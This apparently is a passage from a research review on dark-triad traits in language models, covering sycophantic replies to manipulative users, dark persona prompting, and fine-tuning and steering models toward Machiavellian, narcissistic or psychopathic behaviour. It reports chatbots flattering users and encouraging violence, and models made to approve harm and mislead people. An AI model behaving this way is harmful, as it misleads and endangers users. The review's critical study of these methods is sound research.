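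Nearly all the replies that reinforced the behaviour were to mild messages. Qwen corrected the user in every serious case but reinforced the behaviour in 23% of the mild ones, and Llama's rate was eight times as high for mild messages as for medium ones. Some of these classifications are debatable. In one mild message, a user says they answer honestly when their parents ask about a brother's financial risks and a sister's spending, and asks if it is natural that the parents have come to trust the user's judgment more. Llama and Qwen said yes and praised the user's maturity, which counted as reinforcing. GPT-5 also began by saying yes, but its reply counted as corrective because it added advice on how to be fair to the siblings. Claude found several "red flags" in the message. Any of these answers could be reasonable, though Qwen's was perhaps too enthusiastic.

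It would be a mistake to add these results to a model's aggression score, because a model that tells a manipulative user they did nothing wrong is being too agreeable, while people high in the dark traits tend to be disagreeable. Excessive agreeableness and aggression may even need opposite corrections. Among the replies that corrected the user, Claude's were rated lowest for caring and contained more disapproval than care, while Llama's caring ratings were more than eight times as high as Claude's. A measure of coldness would therefore put Claude at the darker end, although it was the only model that never endorsed what the user had done. Four models are too few to show that warmth causes approval, but the comparison does show that a model's tone can be a very misleading guide to whether it approves of the user's behavior.

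In long private conversations, the problem may be much worse than these single messages suggest. Small (2026) reports in *Stanford Researchers Analyzed 391,562 AI Chatbot Messages. What They Found Is Disturbing* that the researchers studied the chats of 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. When these users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged violence in 33% of cases, twice as often as they discouraged it. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained insincere flattery. Because the study included only people who reported harm, the 33% can't be taken as the rate for ordinary users, and a chatbot that had calmed someone down would probably not have been in the sample.

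## Models instructed to play dark or aggressive characters

Researchers can instruct a model to play a hostile character, usually by describing the character in a few sentences at the start of the prompt. They then have the model answer questions, play a game or react to a classmate as that character. They can change only the description and keep the model and the scene the same, which gives them more control than they have in studies of people.

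Assigning a model a Machiavellian, narcissistic or psychopathic role can show whether it can portray that type accurately and distinguish it from the other two. If the model writes the same villain whether the prompt asks for a narcissist or a psychopath, readers can't infer the trait from the dialogue. But these portrayals don't show how the model behaves without an assigned role, since a model that is mild by default may still play a ruthless character on request.

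The traits the researchers assigned also matter. Only one of the main experiments below assigned Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy separately. The others assigned a general level of selfishness, a kind of childhood aggression, or just an age, gender or religion.

### Several dark traits, one bad character

Wubuli and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics & Behavior*, compared the moral judgements of 404 people with 2,092 responses from GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek. The prompts told the models to be, for example, highly Machiavellian, deeply narcissistic or profoundly humane. The dark traits included sadism as well as Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The newsletter Beautiful Minds describes the study in *What AI Gets Wrong When It Plays a Personality*. Its author helped build the questionnaire on light traits that the researchers used, which Skvarc and colleagues also gave to Australian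 adults.

The researchers scored the answers with the CNI model, a statistical method for moral dilemmas. *Associations of Aversive (‘dark’) Traits and Affiliative (‘light’) Traits with Moral-Dilemma Judgments* (2024) had already related the same traits to its three measures in people. Each dilemma comes in several versions. A moral norm either forbids the action or requires it, and the action does either more good than harm or more harm than good. From the pattern of answers, the method estimates three probabilities:

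- C is the probability that the consequences decide the answer.
- N is the probability that the norm decides it when the consequences don't.
- I is the probability of doing nothing when neither decides.

When an action does more good than harm, the chance that someone takes it is:

if a norm forbids it: C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

if a norm requires it: C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

The difference between the two is (1 − C)N. Someone with a C of 0.2 and an N of 0.5 is therefore 40 percentage points more likely to act when the norm requires it. If N is zero, the norm makes no difference.

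In the human sample, which came from China, people higher in Machiavellianism and sadism were less sensitive to norms, and people higher in Kantianism were more sensitive to them. The language models' dark characters were likewise less sensitive to norms than their light ones. But the dark characters' sensitivity was close to zero, which Beautiful Minds calls flatter than any actual person's. The four dark traits also produced basically the same pattern of answers, although the prompts explained how they differ. The light traits were similarly hard to tell apart from one another.

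The comparison may explain some of the flatness. Most people in a survey are moderate on most traits, whereas a prompt for a "high" Machiavellian describes an extreme case. A fairer test would assign the characters the same range of scores as the 404 people. The merging is harder to dismiss, but it comes from moral dilemmas, which leave out the situations in which the traits should differ most, such as an insult to the narcissist or a chance of promotion for the Machiavellian.

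Jiao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When AI “possesses” personality*, reported more success with GPT-4 and the Chinese model ERNIE 4.0. They assigned the models good and evil personalities at different levels and compared 4,832 model responses with those of 370 people. The models could simulate the levels, and the assigned personality changed their moral judgements. This is compatible with what Wubuli and colleagues found, because a model may be able to vary how bad a character is without being able to play different kinds of bad character.

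Some prompts make it impossible to distinguish the three profiles because they combine all three traits in one character. The dark persona in *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026), a study of steering, manipulates others, feels entitled to special treatment and has no remorse.

### Pensioners, senior experts and believers

In the preprint *Lighting the Dark Side of the Model* (Kratzke, Beuter and Janneck, 2026), 12 models answered the SD3 as a neutral "human" and as people of three genders, six ages and seven religious backgrounds. None of these personas was dark. Each model answered each statement 100 times per persona, producing more than 540,000 answers.

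The table gives the average scores for some of the personas. The human averages come from the questionnaire's original samples.

| Persona | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral "human" | 2.81 | 3.13 | 2.26 |
| Man | 2.89 | 3.15 | 2.42 |
| Woman | 2.68 | 3.16 | 2.26 |
| 54-year-old senior expert | 2.71 | 3.44 | 1.95 |
| 72-year-old pensioner | 2.56 | 2.80 | 1.70 |
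| Atheist or agnostic upbringing | 2.60 | 2.97 | 2.20 |
| Buddhist | 1.95 | 2.38 | 1.56 |
| Sikh | 1.70 | 2.77 | 1.60 |
| Actual people | 3.20 | 2.83 | 2.16 |

Gender hardly changed the scores, although men typically score higher than women on all three traits. Religion had the strongest effect. All six religious personas lowered all three scores by at least the amount Kratzke and colleagues considered relevant, while the atheist persona lowered none of them by that much.

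The Sikh persona's Machiavellianism score was 1.10 points below the neutral score, or nearly two standard deviations of the human scores. The prompt included nothing about honesty or manipulation. Kratzke and colleagues suggest that religious descriptions activate general moral norms rather than simulating a particular believer. That would also explain why all three scores fell together, much as the light characters merged in the study by Wubuli and colleagues.

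The senior expert persona is an exception. It raised narcissism but lowered psychopathy, so the models can separate the two traits under some prompts, at least in questionnaire answers. Kratzke and colleagues note that the words "senior expert" may have caused the rise in narcissism, rather than the persona's age of 54. The models apparently associate expertise with a high opinion of oneself but not with recklessness.

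### Four simulated eight-year-olds

None of these studies had the characters attack anyone. *"Hot-Blooded" vs. "Cold-Blooded"* (Fu, 2026) simulated aggression directly, though in children and without assigning any of the three dark traits. The model DeepSeek-V3 played all four characters. Alex's aggression is reactive, Bailey's is proactive, Casey's is a mix of the two, and David is not aggressive.

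Fu built the characters from a theory of how children process social situations. A child notices what is happening, interprets it, thinks of a response, evaluates the response and then acts. According to the theory, reactively aggressive children go wrong early in this process by mistaking an accident for an attack. Proactively aggressive children usually understand the situation but regard aggression as a good way to get what they want. Each character had a written description and a set of numbers between 0 and 1. Alex, for example, had 0.85 for anger and 0.90 for the tendency to see hostile intent.

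The characters went through eight scenes involving a classmate called Leo. In some, Leo harmed them, perhaps by accident. He bumped into them so that they stepped in a puddle, or stood laughing after a ball had hit them in the back. In others, they could gain something, such as a pencil case that Leo had left in the library or eight packs of candy to divide among a team. In another scene, the character and some friends had locked Leo in a toilet stall and poured water over him.

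Each run had four turns. The character reacted, the same language model wrote a response from a classmate or developed the scene, the character acted, and the character reacted again or reflected. Fu ran every combination of character and scene 60 times, or 1,920 runs in total. A language model that was not told which description had produced the text then rated it on scales from 0 to 10.

| Character | Anger | Retaliation | Dominance | Selfishness | Feeling others' distress |
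|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex (reactive) | 7.32 | 7.43 | 7.15 | 5.98 | 8.20 |
| Bailey (proactive) | 1.36 | 0.62 | 7.52 | 6.87 | 0.43 |
| Casey (mixed) | 5.27 | 7.58 | 8.38 | 8.22 | 0.40 |
| David (non-aggressive) | 1.33 | 0.08 | 1.37 | 1.05 | 9.03 |

Alex is a furious child who retaliates but empathizes with others, while Bailey is a calm child with almost no empathy for anyone. Fu's significance tests compare each aggressive character only with David, but the differences between Alex and Bailey in anger, retaliation and empathy are far too large to be due to chance.

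However, Alex and Bailey scored almost the same on dominance, and Alex was nearly as selfish. Alex's description is of a sensitive, lonely boy who can't control his temper, and nothing in it suggests that he wants power or more than his share. DeepSeek-V3 seems to have made him dominant and selfish because he is aggressive, which looks like a milder form of the merging that Wubuli and colleagues found.

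This also affects how to read one of Fu's main caveats. The four characters differed in all eight scenes, whereas interviews with real children separated the types adequately in only five. Fu concludes that the simulation separates reactive and proactive aggression too sharply in neutral situations, such as sharing out candy. (The children may also have given socially acceptable answers there, as Fu points out.)

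But Fu measured separation as the gap between the highest and lowest of the four characters on whichever rating spread them furthest apart. In the candy scene, that rating was dominance, on which Casey scored 8.38 and David 1.37. Alex and Bailey were only 0.37 apart. On this measure, the simulation exaggerated the difference between aggressive children and a nice one much more than the difference between two kinds of aggression.

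### If the prompt describes the type

If the prompt says that Alex is angry and the text then shows an angry boy, Fu's experiment may have returned only what the researcher put in. Fu calls this the circularity problem and answers that the coder was blind to the descriptions, so the ratings should reflect what the characters did rather than what the prompt called for.

A coder who knows that Alex is supposed to be angry may find anger in a neutral sentence. Blind coding prevents this by hiding the description, but it doesn't remove anger that the model was instructed to write. Alex's description says his first thought is almost always that the other boy "did it on purpose", and he scored 9.91 out of 10 for seeing hostile intent. A coder who hadn't read the description would give much the same score, because the model followed it.

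Bailey's description goes further and covers particular events. It instructs him to treat it as an accident when someone stumbles into him or when "a ball flying wild in a game" hits him, and not to take a nearby child's laughter as proof of anything. Two of the eight scenes contain almost exactly these events, and both count towards his anger score. His calm in them is therefore no evidence that the model inferred how a calculating child would respond.

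The coder read the characters' narrated thoughts as well as their behaviour. When Leo was in pain, Bailey said, "I don't feel anything. Like, not bad for him." A coder can rate Bailey's empathy near zero from that line alone, without inferring it from his actions.

Fu also points out that most ratings hardly changed between runs with different random seeds, and takes this as a sign that such simulations are more than random mimicry. The result rules out luck, but it doesn't answer the objection about circularity, because a clear instruction should produce similar text every time.

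Recovering the type shows that DeepSeek-V3 could turn four fairly long descriptions into suitable behaviour and keep the characters up for four turns. This could be useful for trying out scenes before showing them to children, one of the purposes Fu suggests. It does not provide the "solid empirical support" for the theory of aggression that Fu claims, because the theory was in the prompt. Only results that the prompt did not specify could count for or against the theory, and the theory does not predict the clearest of these, Alex's dominance.

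Fu also calculated, for the candy scene, how far each measure depended on the character and scene rather than the random seed, on a scale where 1 means the seed made no difference. The dominance rating scored 0.97. The number of packs the characters kept scored 0.61, and the numbers they gave to Leo and the other two teammates scored 0.39, 0.17 and 0.11. A low figure could mean that the division varied at random or that all four characters divided the candy similarly. In either case, the description controlled how domineering a character seemed much more reliably than how much candy he gave away.

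### Selfish reasons and ordinary choices

Economic games make it easier to compare what a character says with what it does. Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026), in *When artificial minds negotiate*, had 17 open models play the Ultimatum Game. The proposer offers to divide €40 either equally or with €32 for the proposer and €8 for the responder. The responder can accept or reject the offer, and if the responder rejects it, both get nothing. In this study, the responder always received the unequal offer.

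The prompts assigned one of five levels of the dark core, which is what the dark traits have in common. This study therefore can't show whether models distinguish Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. At the lowest level, the character rarely harms others and puts fairness before personal gain. At the highest, the character is willing to harm or manipulate people, and the prompt reads, "You ruthlessly pursue your own interests, often at the expense of others". The models also had to give a reason for each choice.

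| Choice | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposers offering the equal split | 91% | 42% | 17% |
| Responders accepting the unequal split | 69% | 92% | 75% |

As proposers, the models acted on the description, and their share of equal offers fell more steeply than people's did as the character got darker. In the human data Ferraz and colleagues used for comparison, equal offers fell from 90% among the least dark people to 34% among the darkest. Averaged over all five levels, the models made equal offers only 49% of the time, compared with 81% for people. Ferraz and colleagues read this as a sign of more selfish baseline tendencies, but the average gives the ruthless characters the same weight as the kind ones, so it doesn't measure what the models do by default.

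As responders, the models changed their reasons much more than their choices. Their justifications followed the same trend in both roles, with the word "fairness" falling from 89% at the lowest level to 9% at the highest and "gain" rising from 30% to 73%. Acceptance rose and then fell. Ferraz and colleagues conclude that the models followed the personality prompts in their language without a corresponding change in motivation.

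That conclusion doesn't follow from the choices. A ruthlessly selfish responder should accept because €8 is better than nothing, and a kind one may also accept, out of generosity or a wish to cooperate. Their justifications should therefore differ, as they did. The drop in acceptance at the two highest levels is harder to explain, since rejecting the offer costs the selfish character money. Ferraz and colleagues suggest that safety training may resist the most selfish roles.

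The average also hides large differences between models. Five accepted every offer at every level, while one accepted only about a fifth of all offers. Differences between models accounted for 42% of the variation in responders' choices, and the assigned level accounted for only 4%. Another 26% came from models reacting differently to the levels. Some models' choices therefore changed with the personality, but these changes partly cancelled out in the average.

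The paper is inconsistent about how people behave in the responder's role. According to its introduction, darker people accept unfair offers more readily, but in its results, acceptance falls by 76 percentage points from the lowest to the highest level of dark traits. Either way, the change in people is large and the models' average change is small, but it is unclear whether the models should have accepted more unfair offers or fewer.

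Ferraz and colleagues also tested five models with stronger prompts that spelled out what each level meant for the payoffs. Responders' choices then rose with the assigned level, but acceptance rates moved further from human rates in every model. The same circularity arises here, because the more precisely a prompt specifies how a dark character chooses, the less the choice reveals about what the model had already learned.

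A different game, the Uncostly Retaliation Game, would separate gain from revenge as motives, because the responder can punish the proposer without losing anything. A character interested only in money has no reason to punish in this game, while a vengeful one does. When Hilbig and colleagues used it with people, those high in the dark core punished strongly. *When Artificial Minds Negotiate* (2025), an earlier version of the same study, also cites research in which people high in Machiavellianism tended to accept even small offers. A model that distinguished Machiavellian from vengeful characters would make the Machiavellian accept the €8 and the vengeful one punish whenever it could do so without losing anything.

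### Naming the trait from the aggression alone

In a better experiment, a researcher would assign each of the three traits separately and ask people who haven't seen the prompts to name the trait from the hostile lines. The character descriptions would have to say what the character wants and thinks of himself without saying how he reacts to insults or opportunities, or the experiment would repeat the problem with Bailey. The researcher would also have to remove the characters' private thoughts from the transcripts, along with giveaways such as a character calling himself superior to everyone.

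With 90 quarrels, 30 for each trait, raters who guessed at random would name about 30 correctly, give or take four or five. A total of 36 could easily be luck, but 45 would be hard to attribute to luck. The researcher should also report which traits the raters confused, because raters who called every character a psychopath would get all 30 psychopaths right but do no better overall than guessing.

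The same characters would then play out versions of the promotion dispute between Marcus and Dana that omit either the insult or the promotion. A narcissistic Marcus should be most hostile when Dana insults him, and a Machiavellian Marcus should threaten her only when there is a promotion to win. For psychopathy, a threat from Dana would have to be a rough substitute for the blast of noise.

A model could pass one half of this test and fail the other. If raters recognised the narcissist but the character was equally hostile in every version, the model would have imitated how a narcissist talks without responding to what provokes one.

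None of the studies above ran the whole test. Fu included both provocations and chances to gain something, but rated anger only in the three scenes where Leo hurt or inconvenienced the character, and dominance only in the candy scene. Readers therefore cannot compare a character's anger or dominance across the two kinds of trigger.

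## Models altered by training or steering to show dark traits

Besides assigning a role in the prompt, which leaves the model unchanged, researchers can alter the model itself by fine-tuning or steering. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a small set of examples. This changes the model's weights, so the effect carries over into every later conversation. Steering changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, without changing the weights. Its effect on the activations ends when the researcher switches it off.

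Researchers can use training and steering to test whether Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy are separate traits inside a model, though neither method shows how an unaltered model behaves. If the traits are separate, training a model to be narcissistic should raise its narcissism more than its psychopathy, and a researcher should be able to make a model vengeful without also making it scheming.

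### Training on questionnaire answers

In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models to be Machiavellian, narcissistic or psychopathic and compared the results with tests of 318 people. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, a smaller version of each, two of Google's Gemini Flash models and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

The training examples came from older questionnaires that each measure one of the traits. Every example paired a statement with "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree", whichever gave the higher score for the trait. The sets were very small for fine-tuning, with 36 statements for Machiavellianism, 40 for narcissism and 64 for psychopathy. OpenAI's usage policies ruled out 20 of the psychopathy statements for its own models. Lulla and colleagues edited the sets so that half of the answers were "strongly agree" and half were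 "strongly disagree". This was sensible, because a model that had only learned to agree with everything would look Machiavellian on the SD3. They also trained a version of each model on all three sets together, and "light" versions on the opposite answers.

Each version then took the SD3 and several other tests five times. The SD3 shares no statements with the training sets, so memorised answers can't explain a higher score. The table gives the average scores, with the change from the untrained models in brackets.

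| Training | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 |
| Machiavellian | 4.22 (+1.49) | 3.60 (+0.95) | 3.86 (+1.70) |
| Narcissistic | 3.81 (+1.08) | 3.69 (+1.04) | 3.36 (+1.20) |
| Psychopathic | 3.96 (+1.23) | 3.44 (+0.79) | 3.58 (+1.42) |
| All three | 3.99 (+1.26) | 3.76 (+1.11) | 3.57 (+1.41) |

The training made the models' answers darker. The light versions' average across the three traits fell to 1.89, so training on questionnaires did not by itself cause the rise in the dark versions' scores.

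Lulla and colleagues also report trait-specific patterns that match those in people, but these averages give that claim little support. Psychopathy scores rose most and narcissism scores least, whichever trait they trained. Narcissistic training raised psychopathy by 1.20 points and narcissism by only 1.04. Machiavellian training raised psychopathy more than psychopathic training did, perhaps partly because the GPT models had fewer psychopathy statements to learn from.

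Comparing changes within a row is slightly unfair, because psychopathy started lowest and had the most room to rise. A fairer comparison averages the change in the trained trait across the three single-trait training sets, then does the same for the two untrained traits. Every trait and training set counts equally in both averages, so a trait that rises easily can't distort the comparison. The trained trait rose by 1.32 points on average and the untrained traits by 1.16, a difference of 0.16 points, or about an eighth of the rise in the trained trait.

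The evidence for a trait-specific effect is strongest for narcissism. Narcissistic training raised narcissism scores more than Machiavellian or psychopathic training did, and it raised the other traits least. But its advantage over Machiavellian training was only 0.09 points, and the narcissism scores in both groups had standard deviations of at least 0.7. Training mostly made the models darker in general. Similarly, models playing different dark roles gave nearly the same moral judgements.

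### Empathy, harm and lies

The SD3 only records a model's self-descriptions, so the other tests matter more. One was an empathy questionnaire. Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, the ability to recognise what others feel, from affective empathy, sharing those feelings or caring about them. People high in dark traits supposedly keep cognitive empathy but lack affective empathy, so they can find someone's weak spot and feel little reluctance to use it. The questionnaire measures cognitive empathy and two sides of affective empathy, resonance (concern for others) and dissonance (inappropriate reactions, such as pleasure at someone's pain).

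The human results fit this picture best for psychopathy. Low affective empathy was by far the strongest predictor of psychopathy scores, and cognitive empathy added nothing to the prediction. Narcissistic people reported better cognitive empathy than others, but they may only think they read people well, since overrating oneself is part of the trait. The statistical model for narcissism also did slightly worse on held-out participants than guessing the average score for everyone (a cross-validated R² of −.09, against .54 for psychopathy).

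The next table shows the fine-tuned models' results. In the moral dilemmas, the model decided whether to carry out a harmful action that either served a greater good or lacked adequate justification. In the deception game, it had three chances to profit by misleading another player. On the dissonance scale used here, a *lower* score indicates a darker profile.

| Training | Cognitive empathy (1–5) | Affective dissonance (1–5, low is dark) | Unjustified harm | Harm for a greater good | Lies (out of 3) |
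|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 | 4.64 | 22.3% | 49.6% | 1.03 |
| Machiavellian | 3.63 | 2.39 | 54.0% | 71.2% | 1.43 |
| Narcissistic | 4.16 | 3.17 | 40.3% | 67.5% | 1.62 |
| Psychopathic | 3.84 | 2.89 | 50.2% | 70.6% | 1.53 |

All three kinds of training reproduced the general human pattern of lower affective empathy with intact or higher cognitive empathy. The differences between the three kinds of model matched the human data less well. In the human sample, dissonance was most closely linked with psychopathy, but the Machiavellian models had the worst dissonance scores. People high in Machiavellianism were more willing to cause harm for a greater good but hardly more willing to cause unjustified harm. The Machiavellian models changed more on unjustified harm (32 percentage points) than on harm that served a greater good (22 points). Lulla and colleagues describe this as strategic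 moral flexibility, although approving of harm that achieves nothing has no obvious strategic benefit.

The results on lying are hard to interpret. The Machiavellian models lied least of the three when there was something to gain, though they should have lied most. All three averages were within 0.12 of the 1.5 lies out of 3 expected from random answers. In three other rounds, where telling the truth helped the other player, honesty also moved towards chance, from 2.41 out of 3 to between 1.81 and 2.23. Lulla and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning left the models worse at following instructions and too biased towards the short answers they were trained on, so some of the extra lies may be random errors. Such errors can't explain every change, since approval of harm for a greater good rose from about 50% to about 70%, away from chance.

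The study also used a system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the conversation, that described the model as "trained to simulate personality profiles for psychological study" and instructed it to show the traits implied by its earlier answers. The paper doesn't specify whether this prompt was present in training, in testing or in both. The prompt names no trait, so it can't by itself explain why the dark and light versions went in opposite directions. But it encourages the model to extend a pattern of answers into a whole character, which complicates the findings because the study was mainly meant to demonstrate that extension.

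### Training that spreads beyond its examples

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow subject can change its output on many others. Researchers call this emergent misalignment when the result is harmful. Lulla and colleagues review several examples. Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on insecure code or incorrect answers produced toxic replies to unrelated questions. Vaugrante and colleagues found that models trained on wrong answers to trivia questions produced hate speech and harmful stereotypes. Wang and colleagues traced such effects to internal features that represent a "bad persona".

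One explanation is that the model has already learned from its original training data how various kinds of people write. A few dozen examples can then be enough to make it write like one of those kinds of people, including in ways the examples never showed. This would explain how 36 questionnaire answers could change the model's responses to moral dilemmas.

The case for the three labels is also weaker if training on bad code or wrong trivia answers can make a model hostile. A model that becomes hostile after psychopathy training may have learned only that it is playing someone bad. Lulla and colleagues could have tested this by training other models on undesirable answers unrelated to the dark triad, such as careless or dishonest ones. If those models had reached similar scores, the psychological content of the questionnaires would have contributed little.

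### Steering with features

Fine-tuning changes a great many weights at once, and the researcher can't easily see what the changes do. Steering is more selective. At each layer of the network, a language model represents every token as a list of thousands of activations. A single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning, because many concepts share the same numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite the list as a sum of simpler parts, called features:

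h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here h is the list of activations, each d is the fixed direction of one feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is active. The dictionary of features is very large, but training penalises the network for using many at once, so nearly all the f values are zero for any given token. Features found this way often have a recognisable theme, such as threats or legal language. To steer the model, the researcher adds more of the chosen features while the model is writing.

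In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla had Llama-3.3-70B answer 140 questionnaire statements twice, once as a dark character and once as a kind one, and looked for the features that differed most between the two sets of answers. The top three had the labels "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences".

The first feature resembles Machiavellianism and the third somewhat resembles the recklessness of psychopathy, but none obviously matches narcissism. The method was unlikely to produce a separate feature for each trait, because the dark character combined all three in a single description and the comparison could only separate dark from kind.

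The main test was a set of 12 everyday situations that the researchers wrote. The model rated its response to each from 1 to 5, with higher scores for darker choices. The SD3 column in the table shows the average score across the three traits. The researchers also compared the three dark features with three others they found by searching the feature labels for words such as "narcissistic" and "Machiavellian".

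| Condition | Situations (1–5) | SD3 (1–5) | Unjustified harm | Harm for a greater good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.38 | 2.56 | 20% | 20% |
| Dark features, strength 0.2 | 1.60 | 2.72 | 18% | 40% |
| Dark features, strength 0.4 | 2.15 | 3.31 | 48% | 50% |
| Dark features suppressed | 1.33 | 2.51 | 40% | 36% |
| Features found by name | 1.33 | 2.96 | 46% | 56% |
| Machiavellian role in the prompt | 4.83 | 4.66 | 40% | 50% |

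Steering towards the dark features raised the situation score steadily, but only from very low to low. A two-sentence description of a Machiavellian character raised the score more than four times as much. Steering harder wasn't workable, because when the researchers used five features at the same strength, the model failed to give a usable answer to nine of the twelve questions.

Steering with the features found by name made the model describe itself as darker on the SD3 but did not change its answers about the situations. A feature labelled "narcissistic" may therefore represent talk about narcissism more than anything that produces narcissistic choices. Berg and Lulla conclude that the way researchers find features determines how deeply steering affects a model, which is a lot to infer from two sets of three features in one model. The result is still a good reason to test what a feature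 does before trusting its label.

The results on moral dilemmas are much less convincing. Approval of unjustified harm rose from 20% to 48% under dark steering, but it also doubled when the researchers suppressed the dark features, which should have made the model kinder. Almost any interference seems to have raised these scores, so they are weak evidence of dark traits in particular.

### Retaliation for a public insult

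Only two of the twelve situations concern aggression. In one, somebody insults the respondent in public, and dark steering raised the model's willingness to retaliate from 2.00 to 3.40. This is a substantial change, but only on one question. The model was told that it was taking a personality questionnaire and had to reply with a single digit, so even the "behavioural" score is closer to a self-report than to an observation of the model arguing with someone.

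Steering raised the model's psychopathy score most, by 1.35 points, followed by Machiavellianism, by 0.56, and narcissism, by 0.36. This also differs from the human pattern, since in the noise-blast experiment narcissism predicted who reacted to an insult and psychopathy did not. The scores rose in the same order after every kind of dark fine-tuning, which suggests that the order depends more on how models answer the SD3 than on which trait the researchers targeted.

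When Berg and Lulla tested the three features one at a time, the features affected different questions. "Acting without consequences" had the broadest effect and was the only one that increased retaliation (to 2.40) and indifference to bullying. "Manipulation and control" increased exploitation but did not change aggression or callousness. "Disregard for societal expectations" mainly made the model more certain of harmful choices it already favoured. These differences are the study's best evidence that dark behaviour has separable parts, although five runs on a dozen questions can only suggest such a separation. A model that exploits people without retaliating would fit the usual description of Machiavellianism fairly well.

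### How large is an effect of 10.62?

Berg and Lulla give the effect of steering on the situation score as d = 10.62. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Psychologists usually call 0.8 large, so 10.62 sounds astonishing. The difference here is 0.77 points, and the standard deviations are 0.05 and 0.09, which combine to about 0.073:

d = 0.77 / 0.073 ≈ 10.5

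The small gap from the published figure comes from rounding.

In a study of people, the standard deviation measures how much people differ. Here it measures how much one model's answers differ over five runs with identical questions, which is very little. A lower temperature would reduce the variation between runs and make d larger, even if steering had the same effect. So d shows that the change is reliable for this model and these questions, but it can't be compared with effects in human research.

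The same arithmetic undermines the researchers' claim that cognitive empathy remained intact under steering, which would match the human pattern. Cognitive empathy fell from 3.92 to 3.50, and because those scores also hardly varied between runs, d for the fall is about 10 as well. In points on the scale, the fall is modest next to the rise in callousness from 1.77 to 3.73. But the change in the situation score should then be judged in points too, and that change, 0.77, is less than twice the fall in empathy.

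The two papers on empathy score the dissonance scale in opposite directions. In Berg and Lulla, where higher scores are darker, the score rose from 1.25 to 2.33. In Lulla and colleagues, it fell from 4.64 to 2.39 after Machiavellian training. Subtracting the second pair from 6 puts both papers on the same scale and gives a rise from 1.36 to 3.61. Both papers therefore report a change in the same direction, and their untrained models have nearly the same score.

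Berg and Lulla also report synergy, meaning that the three features together did more than the sum of their separate effects. Their figures support this for some individual questions, but not for the whole scale. Retaliation after the insult rose by 1.40 with all three features, compared with 0.40 from the only feature that affected it on its own. On the whole scale, the separate gains of 0.19, 0.34 and 0.32 add up to 0.85, while the combined gain was 0.77, so the features' effects overlap slightly.

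### Does a dark model lie?

*Exploitation Without Deception* reports that steering increased exploitation but did not change lying. If so, different kinds of dark behaviour might depend on separate features. The paper suggests that developers have trained models especially hard against lying, which is plausible.

The evidence for the finding is thin, though. Part of it comes from a deception game like the one Lulla and colleagues used, in which the model recommends option A or option B to another player. The model gave the same answers in every condition, including when its prompt told it to be a ruthless manipulator. When the researchers swapped the payoffs, it still recommended B. Since the model recommended B regardless of who profited, it wasn't choosing between honesty and deception, and the game couldn't have detected a change in either.

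Two of the twelve situations, letting a colleague take the blame and hiding a defect from a car buyer, were about deception and provide better evidence. Both scores stayed at 1.00 under steering, though the results for the Machiavellian role show that they could rise. In that role, the model averaged 4.83 over the twelve questions, which is a total of 58 points out of 60. Because the total was only two points below the maximum, each deception score must have been at least 3, provided the model answered every question.

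But steering did change the model's answers to other questions about misleading people. The model became much more willing to claim credit for a team's work and to let a useful misunderstanding continue. In a dilemma about whether to tell a partner about a sexually transmitted disease, it switched to hiding the disease. Berg and Lulla classify the first as grandiosity, the second as exploitation and the third as a moral violation. A reader could fairly call all three deception, in which case the finding would apply only to two particular lies.

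Lying appeared to increase with fine-tuning but not with steering, but this difference can't be attributed to the methods. The fine-tuned models lied about as often as random answering would, and the steered model's answers in the game didn't depend on the payoffs. It is still unknown whether a model made Machiavellian by either method would lie for gain in a conversation.

### Persona vectors

Researchers can also steer a model without a sparse autoencoder. A persona vector, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, is the difference between two averages:

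v = (average activations with the trait) − (average activations without it)

Developers need only a description of a trait in ordinary language to extract a vector v for it from a model's activations. Adding a multiple of v to the activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Developers can also monitor how far the activations point along v, which might reveal an unwanted change in character after fine-tuning.

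Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, tested vectors of this kind on 14 small and medium-sized models. They measured the Big Five and searched for the strongest setting at which each model still wrote fluently. In 11 of the models, steering changed open-ended answers more than an established method of personality prompting did. Steering had a weak effect in Berg and Lulla's study, but these results show that it isn't always the weaker method.

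When Blas and colleagues used vectors to steer models towards one of the Big Five traits, the others usually changed too. These changes matched the pattern expected from people in only 46% of the cases they could check, and no model matched all of it. Agreeableness and conscientiousness usually moved together, as they do in people, but the expected link between neuroticism and low conscientiousness appeared in only one model. The three dark traits share low agreeableness, so a vector for any one of them would probably affect all three, though Blas and colleagues didn't measure this.

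The researchers did test dark traits informally. In one example, they asked Llama-3.1-8B for a short essay about the film *Finding Nemo* and switched on a sadism vector partway through. The essay then portrayed Nemo's father as a manipulator who enjoyed the fear and suffering of others. When they switched to a different vector, the essay returned to friendship and rescue. Nothing in the essay was hostile to the reader, so even a vector that reliably produces sadistic text may change the characters a model writes about without changing how it treats the user.

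### A lasting trait or a passing state?

The essay also shows how briefly a "trait" can last in a steered model. In people, a trait is a lasting tendency, while a state such as anger comes and goes. Anyone may shout once in anger, but calling that person narcissistic implies that they will probably shout again at the next slight.

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, had the model write about 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They averaged its activations over the stories for each emotion, then subtracted the average over all emotions. The resulting emotion vectors are similar to persona vectors. The researchers do not claim that Claude feels anything.

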